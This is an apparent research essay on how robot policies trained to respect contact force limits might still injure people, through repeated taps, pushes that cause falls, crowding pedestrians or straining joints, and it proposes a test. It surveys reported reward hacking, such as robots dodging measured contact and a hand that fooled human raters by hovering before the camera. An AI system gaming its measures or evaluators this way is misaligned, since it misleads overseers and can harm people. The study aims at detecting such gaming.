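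### Adding up damage

Bone, tendon and cartilage can fail after many loads that are each too small to break them. Small cracks or tears grow with every load, a process called fatigue failure. Stress fractures in runners are an example. In laboratory tests on tissue samples, the number of loads before failure rises steeply as the load gets smaller. Some ergonomists explain injuries from repeated lifting the same way.

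Engineers estimate fatigue in metal parts with a cumulative damage sum, known as the Palmgren–Miner rule:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of contacts at one force level and N₁ is the number tolerable at that level. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. For example, 50 contacts at a level where 100 are tolerable, plus 200 at a level where 1,000 are tolerable, give D = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

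For robot contact, the difficulty is finding N. A common assumption is

N = (F₁ / F)ᵐ

where F₁ is the force that causes damage in a single contact, F is the force of the repeated contact, and m describes how quickly tolerance grows as the force falls. If bruising starts at three times the load that causes pain, F₁ at the breastbone is about 330 N.

The exponent m is much harder to estimate. The ISO draft's rubbing limits offer a rough guide, because they relate the load on skin to the number of repetitions. The limit halves between one rub and 1,800 rubs, which implies an exponent of about 11. But according to a note in the draft, the underlying study gives higher values for rubbing that lasts less than 200 seconds. If tolerance falls to 5 N/cm² only after 200 rubs, the exponent is about 3.

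The table applies exponents in this range to 240 taps on the breastbone. This assumes that blunt impact follows the same kind of curve as rubbing, and nobody should rely on that assumption when setting a real limit.

| Exponent m | Tolerable taps at 100 N | Damage sum for 240 taps at 100 N | Tolerable taps at 250 N | Damage sum for 240 taps at 250 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 104 |
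| 6 | 1,300 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 45 |
| 11 | 505,000 | 0.0005 | 21 | 11 |

At 250 N, the sum predicts bruising with all three exponents, because that force is close to the level that causes a bruise in a single contact. At 100 N, the prediction ranges from certain injury to almost no damage, depending on the exponent. Repetition is therefore a much clearer concern under the current ISO limit for the chest than under a limit based on the Fraunhofer measurements.

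The Fraunhofer tests caused no injuries, but every row of the table is consistent with that result, so it does not narrow the range. Even with an exponent of 3, thirty impacts that rise evenly to 110 N would give a sum of only 0.3.

The sum also has no term for healing in living tissue, so 240 taps add up to the same harm whether they occur within a minute or over a year. A care robot that knocks someone's elbow four times during each of two daily dressings would deliver about 2,900 knocks a year, but whether they cause damage depends largely on how well the elbow recovers in between. The designer also has to choose what counts as failure, since redness, a bruise and a torn tendon would each require different constants. The sum should cover only one patch of tissue, because taps elsewhere on the body do not wear out that patch.

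### Repeated contact with the head

Research on boxers and American football players has linked years of repeated head impacts, including many that caused no concussion, to lasting brain disease. Counting only concussions would therefore miss part of the risk, much as penalizing a robot policy only for peak force fails to account for repeated taps.

However, the forces in sport are usually much larger than the robot limits allow. The DGUV guidance lists a force limit of 130 N for the forehead. That force would accelerate a freely moving 4.5 kg head at about 3 g, or three times the acceleration of gravity. Impacts in American football typically reach tens of g. The sports research gives a reason to avoid repeated head contact, but it does not show that taps within the robot limit injure the brain.

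The standards mostly rule out contact with the head. DGUV gives no transient multiplier for the skull or face, so it makes no extra allowance for brief contact there, and the ISO draft report requires designers to prevent contact above the shoulders. This works only if the training program includes the exclusion. If the program treats the 130 N value as just another limit, the policy gets no penalty for repeatedly tapping someone's forehead below that force. Designers of dressing and washing robots may not be able to exclude the head, because these robots have to work near it.

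### Would people simply move away?

Most people would step back or press the emergency stop long before the 240th tap. A worker who reacts within a second would be tapped about four times. At 100 N, four taps give a damage sum of only 0.11, even with an exponent of 3. Repeated contact within the limits is therefore more likely to annoy than injure a healthy adult who has room to move.

The DGUV guidance assumes that a person bumped by a robot in free space will dodge, so testers need not expect continuing force. It also requires a way for a trapped person to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

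Moving away does not always remove the incentive, though. If the robot works faster once the person is out of its way, taps that make people step back earn more reward. Training could then favor a policy that taps each person who comes near only a few times, but still uses discomfort to clear the robot's path.

The objection fails for people who cannot move away or call for help. Someone with an arm halfway into a sleeve cannot easily pull it out, and a patient held in a robot's arms cannot step back. A sedated or paralyzed person may be unable to react. People with nerve damage may not feel the taps, and some with dementia may feel them but be unable to explain what is wrong. A factory worker may also put up with repeated bumps to keep pace with the line.

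The limits come from standards that do not cover many of these people. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current ISO 10218-1, excludes healthcare robots, aids for people with physical disabilities, and the lifting or transport of people. The ISO draft report does cover lifting, but it exempts it from the limits on sustained force and allows whatever force the movement requires. A researcher who uses industrial limits to train a care robot therefore also adopts the assumption that the person can get out of the way.

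## Can a robot harm people by moving them rather than striking them?

Someone who steps back to escape a robot's taps can be hurt by the step itself if there are stairs behind them or their balance is poor. A robot can also move a standing person with a steady push, using a force well below the contact limits. The formula that converts those limits into speeds allows the robot to go faster when the person is free to move.

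### Recoil allows a higher speed

The formula is v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ is the reduced mass. For a clamped body part, the effective mass m_H is infinite and μ equals the robot's mass m_R. For a body part that can recoil, μ is smaller, and the permitted speed rises by a factor of

√(1 + m_R / m_H)

Under the same force limit, a 12 kg robot is allowed to hit a 40 kg trunk 1.14 times as fast when the trunk is free to move as when it is clamped. The force limit also doubles for transient contact, which raises the ratio to 2.3. If the robot's effective mass is 60 kg, as it might be for a mobile robot, the ratio is 3.2.

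This is reasonable protection for the tissue, because a body part that gives way absorbs less energy. The remaining energy stays in the movement of the robot and the person. If the 60 kg robot bumps into a free chest at 0.36 m/s, the highest speed the formula allows under the 280 N limit, it carries 3.9 J. At peak compression, only 1.6 J of that has gone into the flesh. Zanella and colleagues focus on the time before the peak, but they point out that leftover energy from a heavy robot can set the person in motion. They advise designers to consider what happens after the impact as well.

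A bump can't move a person very far. However heavy the robot is, a bump at the 280 N limit transfers at most 22 N s of momentum to the trunk in this model, enough to give a 75 kg person a speed of 0.3 m/s. A motor that keeps pushing can transfer more. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* sorts collisions by what follows the initial impact, and treats a free impact as having no force in the second phase. That is correct only if the robot stops or the person gets clear of it.

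### A half-second push

A 100 N push lasting half a second is below the 140 N limit for sustained contact with the chest, so a penalty based on that limit stays at zero. The impulse is 100 × 0.5 = 50 N s. If nothing resists, a 75 kg person ends up moving at 50 / 75 = 0.67 m/s, about half normal walking speed.

Whether the person can stay on their feet without stepping depends on their position and their speed. Researchers combine the two in the extrapolated centre of mass:

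X = x + v / ω₀, where ω₀ = √(g / l)

Here x is the horizontal position of the body's centre of mass, v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and l is the length of the pendulum that represents the body, roughly the height of the centre of mass. X is the point where the feet would have to press on the ground to bring the body to rest upright. If X lies beyond the feet, the person will fall unless they step or grab something.

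With l = 1 m, ω₀ is 3.13 per second, so a speed of 0.67 m/s shifts X by 0.21 m. A foot is about 26 cm long, and people stand with their weight near the middle of it. The shift therefore puts X well past the toes or the heel.

This calculation leaves out several things. The body also travels about 0.17 m during the push, which makes the problem worse, and a push at shoulder height has a longer lever than one at the hips. But people do resist, mainly by pressing down with their toes or heels, which moves the point of pressure under the feet. In the pendulum model, the distance that this point must move to avoid a step is

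d = (F l / m g) × (e^(ω₀τ) − e^(−ω₀(T − τ)))

where F is the force of the push, T is how long it lasts, m is the person's mass, and τ is the delay before they react. With an instant reaction, d is 11 cm, which a foot can just about provide. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, it is 17 cm, which is beyond the end of the foot. A person who saw the push coming might therefore stay in place, while one who didn't would have to step. The model still ignores the hips and arms, which people also use to keep their balance.

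### How hard a push makes people step?

Experiments suggest that much smaller pushes can make people step. Sturnieks, Menant and colleagues (2013), in *Force-Controlled Balance Perturbations Associated with Falls in Older People*, tested 242 people aged about 80 who lived independently. A motor pulled on a belt around each person's pelvis in an unpredictable direction. The force built up over 0.3 seconds, held for 0.2 and faded over 0.1. The researchers asked participants to step only if they had to, and recorded the lowest force that made them step.

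In *Predicting reactive stepping in response to perturbations by using a classification approach* (2020), Emmens, van Asseldonk and colleagues pushed and pulled ten young adults at the pelvis for 0.2 seconds at a time. The participants counted backward in steps of 13 so that they would react naturally. The threshold in this study was the strongest force that did not cause a step.

The last three columns of the table are calculated from each group's average force and body mass, assuming no resistance.

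| Group | Direction | Stepping threshold (N) | Impulse (N s) | Speed gained (m/s) | Shift in X from speed (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | forward | 81 | 16 | 0.22 | 7 |
| Young adults | backward | 54 | 11 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Older adults | forward | 50 | 20 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Older adults | backward | 46 | 18 | 0.26 | 8 |
| Older adults | sideways | 71 | 28 | 0.40 | 13 |

The 100 N push delivers between 1.8 and 4.6 times these impulses. For older adults pulled backward, the average threshold is about a quarter of the 180 N that the DGUV guidance allows for sustained contact with the pelvis, and below the 50 N ceiling for the class of light robots in ISO 10218-1. In the earlier example, a 50 N limit stopped the kitchen robot from pushing people aside, but it would probably not be enough with people in their eighties.

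The younger group withstood more force than the older group but stepped at a smaller impulse. The younger group's pushes were shorter and its instructions were different, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of age. It does show that predicting a step from force or impulse also requires knowing how long the push lasted.

Body mass also affects how much force it takes to make someone step. *Maintaining balance against force perturbations*, a study of Parkinson's disease, found that it was the main factor with a consistent influence on the stepping threshold. Someone who weighs 45 kg would step at 33 N, based on the young adults' backward threshold of 7.4% of body weight. The contact limits are the same for everyone, so they protect a light person less against being moved. A limit on how far a contact disturbs someone's balance would address this more directly.

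The older participants took an average of 0.75 seconds to lift a foot after a backward pull began. By then the pull had ended, and so had the half-second window that the COVR test protocol sets for finding the peak force of a transient contact.

Mobile robots can produce forces in this range even when a controller limits contact force. In tests reported in *Unfreezing Social Navigation* (2022), a 45 kg robot drove into one of the paper's authors, who stood still, at 0.5 to 1.25 m/s. The robot's planned motion headed for a point 4.5 metres ahead without accounting for the person, while a second controller regulated the contact force. The force peaked above 150 N in most runs and averaged about 52 N. That average is higher than the older adults' backward threshold, but the two forces are not equivalent because a bumper pushes lower on the body than a belt around the pelvis.

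### From a step to a fall

Taking a step is not an injury. In the year after the test, 44% of the older participants fell at least once. Those whose backward threshold was below the median were 68% more likely to fall at home, with a wide margin of error (1% to 180%). Sturnieks and colleagues therefore found that a low threshold is a sign of being prone to falling, not that a 46 N push makes people fall. However, 36% of participants needed more than one step to recover from a backward pull that only just made them step. The study also excluded people with serious neurological or muscular impairments, who would probably have less margin before losing their balance.

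Other researchers hold people in a forward lean with a cable and then release it without warning. *The ability to increase the base of support and recover stability* cites earlier results in which older adults were less able to recover with a single step once the cable carried more than 23% of their body weight. In the pendulum model, that lean puts X about 23 cm ahead of the point where the feet press on the ground. An unresisted 100 N push would leave X about 38 cm ahead of the starting point, or 25 cm beyond the toes. The push could therefore bring an older person close to the limit of what one step can correct. This comparison is rough because the lean was measured and the effect of the push was calculated.

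A fall can injure a person much more severely than the contact that caused it. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a mobility robot into crash-test dummies of a man and a small child. When the robot hit the child dummy's head, the risk of serious head injury was very low at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s and 14% at 3.1 m/s. But falling to the concrete floor could cause a serious head injury at any of these speeds. In 1 of the adult dummy's 3 falls and 7 of the child dummy's 14, a serious head injury was more likely than not. The paper also gives overall figures of 70% at low speed and 66% at high speed, which are hard to reconcile with those counts. In 18% of cases, the dummy folded up and landed on its shoulders first, which spared the head.

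The collision speed matters so little because the robot only has to push the person past the point where they can recover their balance, and gravity then supplies most of the energy. The robot in the bump example carried 3.9 J. When a 75 kg person falls and their centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases almost 600 J.

The crash tests do not measure how often a bump from a robot would make a person fall. Paez-Granados and Billard studied falls as a worst case, and they note that a dummy does not react as a person would. A healthy young adult may recover from a bump that would knock down someone with limited mobility, and anyone is more likely to recover if they see the robot coming.

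### Obstacles, other machines and joints

A person who stays upright can still end up somewhere dangerous, such as against a hot stove, on a flight of stairs or in the path of another machine. A cost function that depends only on the force between the robot and the person stays at zero in all of these cases.

Suppose a robot uses a padded arm to push someone from behind with 100 N until their abdomen meets the corner of a worktop. The pressure under the pad is low, but if the corner touches 0.5 cm² of the person, the pressure there is 200 N/cm², well above ISO's limit of 140 N/cm² for sustained contact with the abdomen. The push has also become clamping. Zanella and colleagues call these two kinds of sustained contact pushing and crushing, and one can turn into the other without any change in the robot's movement. A training program that still classes the contact as free will apply the wrong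 limit.

Moving a limb can strain a joint far from the point of contact. If a robot pulls with 60 N at right angles to an outstretched arm, at the wrist 0.6 m from the shoulder, it produces a torque of 36 N m at the shoulder. Pulling with 140 N, the sustained limit for the back of the hand, would produce 84 N m. That limit is based on pain where the robot touches the hand, so it does not show whether the shoulder can bear the load. A shoulder that is stiff after a stroke may reach the end of its range early, and a dressing robot's policy that is rewarded for getting a sleeve on would gain from pulling further. Dressing robots are an obvious place to look for this problem, since some policies trained for dressing in 2019 shoved people.

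### What the standards cover

ISO 10218-2 mentions falls, but mainly in contexts other than a robot moving someone. A table in its European edition matches each legal requirement for machinery to the clauses that satisfy it. For the risk of slipping, tripping or falling, the table lists clauses on layout and two other topics, but not the clause on power and force limiting. That legal requirement concerns surfaces where people walk or stand. The omission is only indirect evidence that the power and force limiting clause doesn't address falls, since a clause can deal with a hazard without appearing in that row. Annex M, which contains the force and pressure limits, is marked "informative", so it gives guidance rather than requirements.

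ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, comes closer to these hazards. ISO lists its revision as a final draft that will replace the 2014 edition. The 2024 version of the draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has clauses on instability during travel, while carrying loads and in a collision. These clauses belong to a group on robot motion and probably concern the robot's balance more than a bystander's.

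The draft's most relevant clauses are in its part on wearable robots. They cover instability after a collision or intended contact, hazards from assistive forces, joint injuries from assistance that moves a joint past its range of motion, and badly coordinated movement. A separate robot arm can cause the same joint injury by pulling on someone's wrist, but it is not a wearable robot. The draft also excludes medical devices and sets no requirements for transporting people.

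Robots that balance raise a further problem because most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when standing still, according to a report on humanoids by IEEE (2025), the engineering association. BSI, the British standards body, gave a similar reason for a new standard, saying that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. An emergency stop that cuts the power may drop such a robot onto the person it was touching. The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public, and it leaves the integration of these robots into particular applications to a later part.

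Balance also affects how a humanoid pushes. Pushing a person gives the robot an equal and opposite impulse, so a push of 50 N s would send an unbraced 35 kg robot backward at 1.4 m/s. The robot has to lean into the push, and it may fall toward the person if they then step aside. A policy penalized for falling could also learn to steady itself on whoever is nearby. Both risks are inferences from the mechanics.

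### Moving people without touching them

A robot that drives straight at someone can make them step aside without touching them. The contact force is zero, so the robot meets any contact limit, however low, and incurs no contact penalty.

Training can favor this behavior when the simulated people get out of the way. Research on crowd navigation commonly simulates pedestrians with a rule called ORCA, in which each pedestrian chooses a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming its neighbors will do their share. *L2B* (2020) describes the situation as a social dilemma between the robot and the crowd, and treats the crowd as a single agent whose behavior stays fixed while the robot learns. If that behavior includes giving way, a robot can save time by leaving all the avoiding to the people.

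Researchers have long been able to switch off simulated pedestrians' reactions to the robot. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) tested its policies in a visible setting, where pedestrians react to the robot, and an invisible one, where they react only to one another and the robot has to do all the avoiding. The paper used the invisible setting mainly as a clean test of the robot's reasoning. *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024) makes the robot invisible to keep it from learning an aggressive policy that heads too directly for its goal and gets too close to people.

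Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, measured how much difference the setting makes by training three models in each of two settings and testing every model in both, with 1,250 test runs per setting. Their policy earned 10 points for reaching the goal, lost 20 for a collision and gained a small amount for progress. A Lagrangian method also limited how much it could intrude on the space around people's current and predicted positions.

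| Simulated people in training | Collisions when people ignore the robot (%) | Collisions when people avoid the robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the robot | 2.93 | 0.08 |
| Avoided the robot | 49.52 | 0.93 |

The policy trained with cooperative people had collisions in fewer than 1% of runs with them, largely because they gave way. When pedestrians stopped giving way, it hit someone in almost half the runs, even though its training had included a collision penalty and a limit on coming too close.

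This is good evidence that a learned policy can come to rely on people yielding, but weaker evidence that the policy pushed them aside. The robot might have crowded people because that was faster, or it might never have learned to avoid them because it rarely had to. Collision rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the pedestrians' paths with and without the robot would help.

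A robot can reach its goal faster by crowding people. With pedestrians who ignored the robot, Yao and colleagues raised its budget for intrusions from 0.4 to 1.2. Its average time to reach the goal fell from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds, but the share of time it spent in people's future paths rose from 2.7% to 7.3%, and collisions rose from 2.8% to 6.2%.

Training with simulated pedestrians who ignore the robot removes the reward for intimidation, because approaching them never clears the path. In a test on a real robot, a policy trained this way slowed down for someone crossing its path and passed behind them. But a robot that expects no cooperation may find no way through a dense crowd and stop. Real people may also still jump aside when the robot passes at a permitted distance, and the simulation doesn't capture this risk because its pedestrians cannot stumble or take fright. An older person who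 needs a second step to recover from a light pull may well be at risk when stepping back in a hurry.

### Cars that nudge other drivers

Some researchers have built this kind of influence into a planner on purpose. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) describes autonomous cars that make better use of the road by getting human drivers to change lanes, slow down or speed up. In simplified form, the car chooses its actions u_A to solve

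maximise R_A(u_A, u_H(u_A))

where R_A is the car's reward and u_H(u_A) is the response it predicts from the human driver. Because the human's response is inside the function that the car maximizes, the planner will produce whatever maneuver gets the most useful response. The paper acknowledges that this can implicitly manipulate the driver.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes an autonomous car that gets a human driver to change lanes without touching their car. It estimates how fast the driver behind it wants to go. If it judges that the driver wants to go fast, it approaches the widest gap in the next lane and slows down to block the driver, who then changes lanes. Any harm would come from a rushed lane change or from a third car.

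People eventually resist a robot's attempts to influence them. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested an autonomous car meant to slow human drivers over repeated encounters. Online participants chose whether to yield or pass, and 12 others used a driving simulator. The car slowed people at first, but by the end the online participants passed it significantly more often, and the simulator drivers had learned to anticipate and avoid it.

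These cars show that optimizing a reward can lead a machine to pressure people when the reward depends on how they respond. Their planners use an explicit model of the driver, however, so they do not show that a policy would discover the same tactics in training. The adaptation result is only partly reassuring, because if people learn to ignore a robot's approach and engineers then retrain it on the new behavior, the robot may learn to come closer to get people to move.

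### When moving people is the task

A robot that helps someone out of a chair has to move them, so a rule against disturbing anyone's balance would make it useless. One view is that consent and purpose decide whether a push is harmful. In the balance experiments, a motor pulled people aged about 80 off balance around 22 times each. Nobody would call this an assault, because the participants had agreed in writing and wore safety harnesses. A kitchen robot that used the same force to clear its path would be pushing people who had not agreed to it and were not wearing harnesses.

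Consent permits a robot to move someone, but it doesn't prevent the movement from injuring them. A person who asked for help can still strain a shoulder during a lift, or fall, so the harness mattered as much as the signed consent.

The draft revision of ISO 13482 defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits. Designers can work with that definition, but it does not require permission from the person being touched. Some people with dementia cannot give meaningful consent, and anyone can change their mind halfway through a lift. Someone who stiffens or leans back may be asking the robot to stop. If the reward depends only on completing the lift, training will favor policies that overcome this resistance as they would any other load.

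## Have learned policies done any of this?

Simulated robots have learned to shove the people they were dressing. But no study appears to have trained a policy on the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 and shown that it harms people while staying within them. The strongest evidence comes from policies that touch simulated or real people. Weaker evidence comes from policies that learned unintended ways to avoid some other measured contact, such as contact between a robot's feet and the floor. The rest is inference from the limits, cost functions and mechanics.

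| Route to harm | Seen in policies that touch people | Seen with another measured contact | Inferred only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading the load | No known case | Simulated robots that moved without using their feet | A hold that keeps every contact under its limit while the total load does harm |
| Repeating brief contacts | No known case | No known case | Taps that each stay under the limit for brief contact |
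| Pushing people | Dressing robots that shoved a simulated person, before training included any force cost | Crowd robots that avoided collisions only because people gave way | A push under the limit that makes someone fall |

### Dressing robots that shoved people

In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to put a hospital gown or a T-shirt on a simulated person. A second learned policy controlled the person, and both policies trained on one shared reward. At first, this reward came from earlier work on simulated people who dress themselves. It rewarded progress into the garment and penalized stretched cloth and awkward poses, but had no term for force on the person. The robots learned to stretch the garment against the person's neck or to shove the person with large forces.

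All three conditions for harmful behavior were present: the force went unmeasured, the robot could apply it, and it helped with the task. But the robots weren't gaming a force limit, because training did not yet penalize force. The result shows that a dressing task can reward pushing people, so a contact limit would have to work against that incentive. The simulated person may also have made shoving easier to learn, because its policy was also rewarded for fast dressing and it had less reason to resist than a real person would.

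The team then made two changes. Progress beyond a set point on the arm stopped earning more reward, so the robot no longer gained by pulling the sleeve hard into the underarm or neck. They also added a force penalty:

r_c = −½ − ½ tanh(w_scale (f_max − w_mid))

Here f_max is the size of the largest aggregated force on the person at that moment, w_mid is the force at which r_c reaches −½, and w_scale sets how steeply the penalty rises. For light contact r_c is close to 0. It levels off at −1, so beyond a certain force, pushing harder adds almost nothing to the penalty. In the task with one sleeve, the penalty had a weight of 5, so it could subtract at most 5 points per step. Progress had a weight of 40, with a bonus of another 40 for reaching the set point.

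The penalty applies at every step, so prolonged or repeated force adds up. But like other costs based on peak force, it may not count a second squeeze elsewhere on the body.

The penalty weight was hard to choose. With a low weight, the robots dressed the person but used unsafe forces. A policy trained from scratch with a strong penalty never succeeded, and the robot held the garment just out of the person's reach. A policy moves almost at random early in training, so it makes many accidental contacts before it first gets an arm into a sleeve. With a strong penalty, staying away scores better than trying, and training can get stuck on that behavior.

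Clegg and colleagues solved this by training in stages (a curriculum). They first trained policies with a low penalty until the policies could dress the person, then continued training with a stronger penalty that grew in proportion to the largest force. The table shows how often the largest force in an episode stayed below 50 N.

| Task and simulated person | Before the second stage (% of episodes) | After it (% of episodes) |
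|---|---|---|
| One sleeve, full ability | 9 | 95 |
| One sleeve, limited elbow movement | 19 | 95 |
| One sleeve, weak muscles | 33 | 65 |
| Two sleeves, full ability | 2 | 91 |

The second stage clearly reduced the peak force, though it worked least well for people with weak muscles. The results don't show whether the robots made up for the lower peak force by pressing in more places or moving the person further.

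Training in this order could itself encourage gaming, though this is an inference. The first stage finds a strategy that works well when force hardly matters, and the second stage starts from that strategy. A robot that has learned to shove may then learn to shove just under the limit and never discover a gentler way to dress someone. *HydroShear* (2026), which trains robots to insert pegs and shelve books by touch, also sets the contact penalty to zero in the first stage and turns it on in the second.

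The team also tested policies on a real robot, with a humanoid robot standing in for the person. Over 40 trials, the force at the gripper never exceeded 8.35 N, and the robot dressed the arm in at least 90% of trials in each of two arm positions. The researchers had slowed the robot's movements to 40% of what the policy chose. The trials show that a slowed policy can dress a humanoid's arm with little force at the gripper.

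### Moving without using the feet

Two robots have kept a measured contact near zero by putting their weight on a part of the body that the measure left out. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes the earlier case, a six-legged robot meant to keep walking after damage. The researchers described each gait by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five possible values per leg from 0 to 1. A search in simulation looked for the fastest gait for each of the 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations and found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

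In one combination of leg contacts, none of the robot's six legs touches the ground. The robot flipped upside down and still moved quickly, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behavior by AI systems.

The collection also covers a humanoid that Batra and colleagues trained in simulation in 2024. They too searched for as many gaits as possible, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. Walking simulations usually end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. When the team removed this rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

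Neither team penalized foot contact or tried to minimize it. Both searched for a gait at every level of contact, including zero, and would have kept even one much slower than walking. Training with a contact penalty would favor such a gait only if it scored better than the alternatives. These cases therefore show that a robot can move its load to an unmeasured part of its body, but not that a contact limit would lead it to do so.

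A contact penalty that covers only part of the robot leaves the same gap. If it counts only force at the gripper, a care robot can lean on someone with its forearm without being penalized. A penalty that covers every link of the robot and every region of the person's body would close that gap, although the total load could still grow. The height rule was meant to save computing time and stabilize training, but it also prevented the slide. A simple rule about posture might likewise stop a care robot from leaning on people.

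*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of training tasks, one of which is a closer match because it does penalize contact. A simulated six-legged robot has to walk forward while keeping two, three or four of its feet off the floor. An episode ends if the torso leaves a permitted range of heights, which probably stops the robot from sliding on its belly, but it may still be able to rest on its lower legs. The benchmark scores only reward and cost, so the scores do not show which parts of the robot carried its weight. Recording the contact force on every part would show this.

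The nearest parallel for repeated contact comes from the computer game StarCraft II. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that earned reward for damaging enemy units, including units with shields that regrow. Although the agents could have destroyed these units, they let the shields recover and then damaged them again. A limit for brief contact that restarts with every touch renews in a similar way. The parallel is loose, though, because the agents were collecting a reward and had no limit to stay within.

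The crowd-navigation policies that relied on people giving way come closer to gaming a contact cost, because their training did penalize collisions.

### Errors in simulated contact

Policies can also exploit mistakes in how a program simulates contact or how a person judges it. Dharna and colleagues recount a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiding agents pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, and the physics engine let it pass through the wall. In another experiment, people watched video clips and judged whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

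*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, describes a reward that many methods now copy, which includes a contact term to keep policies from learning not to touch the object. A policy trained under a force limit could similarly learn a posture in which the simulator underestimates the force on a person. No known study has reported a policy doing this.

Some strange contacts in simulation come from the physics engine rather than the policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigated simulated tasks in which objects flew out of their containers. In one episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket wall, and it removed the overlap by throwing the can out at 22 m/s. The team traced the error to a fixed threshold in the engine's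 collision detection. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, so the learned policies had not found an exploit. Such an error could make a contact cost register a violent blow that never happened, so anyone who reports gaming in simulation has to rule it out.

### Robots checked against a 200 N ceiling

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 such policies on simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks with no people present, and checked each episode against up to eight kinds of safety rule. These included a 200 N limit on contact force, used as a stand-in for ISO/TS 15066, and a ban on moving uninvolved objects by more than 5 mm.

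The fifteen policies that completed over 90% of the tabletop tasks still broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. In the kitchen, each policy broke a safety rule in 38% to 56% of its successful episodes.

These violations are not evidence of gaming, because the policies had not been trained to follow these rules. Gaming would produce forces that stay just below the ceiling, but these policies exceeded the limits. Their force violations were also short, typically lasting one control step on the tabletop and four in the kitchen.

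Fan and colleagues then trained one policy further, using 607 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair completed the task, but one followed the rules better. The share of test episodes that kept every rule rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. This comes close to an experiment that could reveal gaming, because force ceilings influenced the training. But the same rules supplied both the training labels and the final score, so a policy that had become gentler in general could get the same result as one that had learned only to satisfy these rules.

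The experiment would be more informative if the researchers chose the training pairs using the force ceilings alone and then checked whether the robot moved more uninvolved objects out of place. Sliding a salt shaker across a counter takes far less than 200 N, so a robot could do it without exceeding the ceilings.

Some humanoids already train with a penalty that ignores contact below a threshold. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) penalizes each listed body part whose contact force has recently exceeded a set value. A policy could game this penalty, but the penalty's design alone does not show that the robot does so.

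### How hard have researchers looked?

Researchers have not looked very hard. To detect a policy that meets the limits but still does harm, a study needs a policy trained to keep force or pressure low, a task that harmful contact would make easier, and a measure of harm that was not used in training. Published studies tend to lack at least one of these.

The refined dressing policies were trained with a force penalty on a task that rewards pushing, but the reported results cover only success and peak force. Mulkana and colleagues measured force in real handovers, but their task offers little incentive to press hard, and they trained the policy on a hand modelled as a flat plate. The hugging humanoid's reward did not encourage squeezing harder.

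Research on robot hands has a similar gap. Simulated fingers can sink into an object, which real fingers cannot do. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, only one of the methods it reviews reports this depth as a test result, and that method measures it in the reference motion the policy is supposed to copy, not while the trained policy is moving the hand.

The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that gaming does not happen. It does suggest that gaming is not common or obvious enough for researchers to find by accident, at least in published trials of handovers, hugs and dressing. But most of the robots in those trials were slow or gentle by design, and robots that must work quickly may behave differently.

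### A test that could settle it

Dressing is a good task for a direct test, because robots have already learned to shove people while doing it. A simulated robot would pull a sleeve onto the arm of a standing person who can stiffen, stumble and fall. The person should move according to fixed rules and not share the robot's reward. Every version of the test would use the same type of neural network and the same training method, such as the Lagrangian method.

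The program would calculate the contact cost from the standard's limits. At every physics step, it would compare each contact with the force and pressure limits for that part of the body, using the limits for both brief and sustained contact. Contact below the limits would add nothing to the cost.

The program would also record harm that the cost leaves out:

- whether the person has to step or falls
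- the torque at the shoulder
- the total load on the chest and abdomen, and how long it lasts
- the number and strength of contacts on each patch of skin

The researchers would decide in advance what level of each measure counts as harmful. They would not use the measures to train policies, adjust settings or choose which policy to keep. Osei similarly kept the true reward out of the cleaning agent's training.

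Four versions of the training would separate the possible explanations:

- **Limits and speed:** the reward favors fast dressing, and the cost contains only the contact limits.
- **Limits without speed:** the cost is the same, but finishing sooner earns nothing extra.
- **Limits plus harm:** the cost also includes the harm measures, to see whether the robot can dress someone quickly without causing harm.
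- **Harm as the goal:** the reward is the harm itself, within the same contact limits. This shows how much harm the limits allow.

The researchers would save each policy after 0.5, 5 and 50 million steps to see the effect of more optimization. Clegg and colleagues needed 28 to 60 million steps, and about a day on a rented 36-core machine, to train on one task. At that speed, ten runs of each version would take roughly 40 machine-days.

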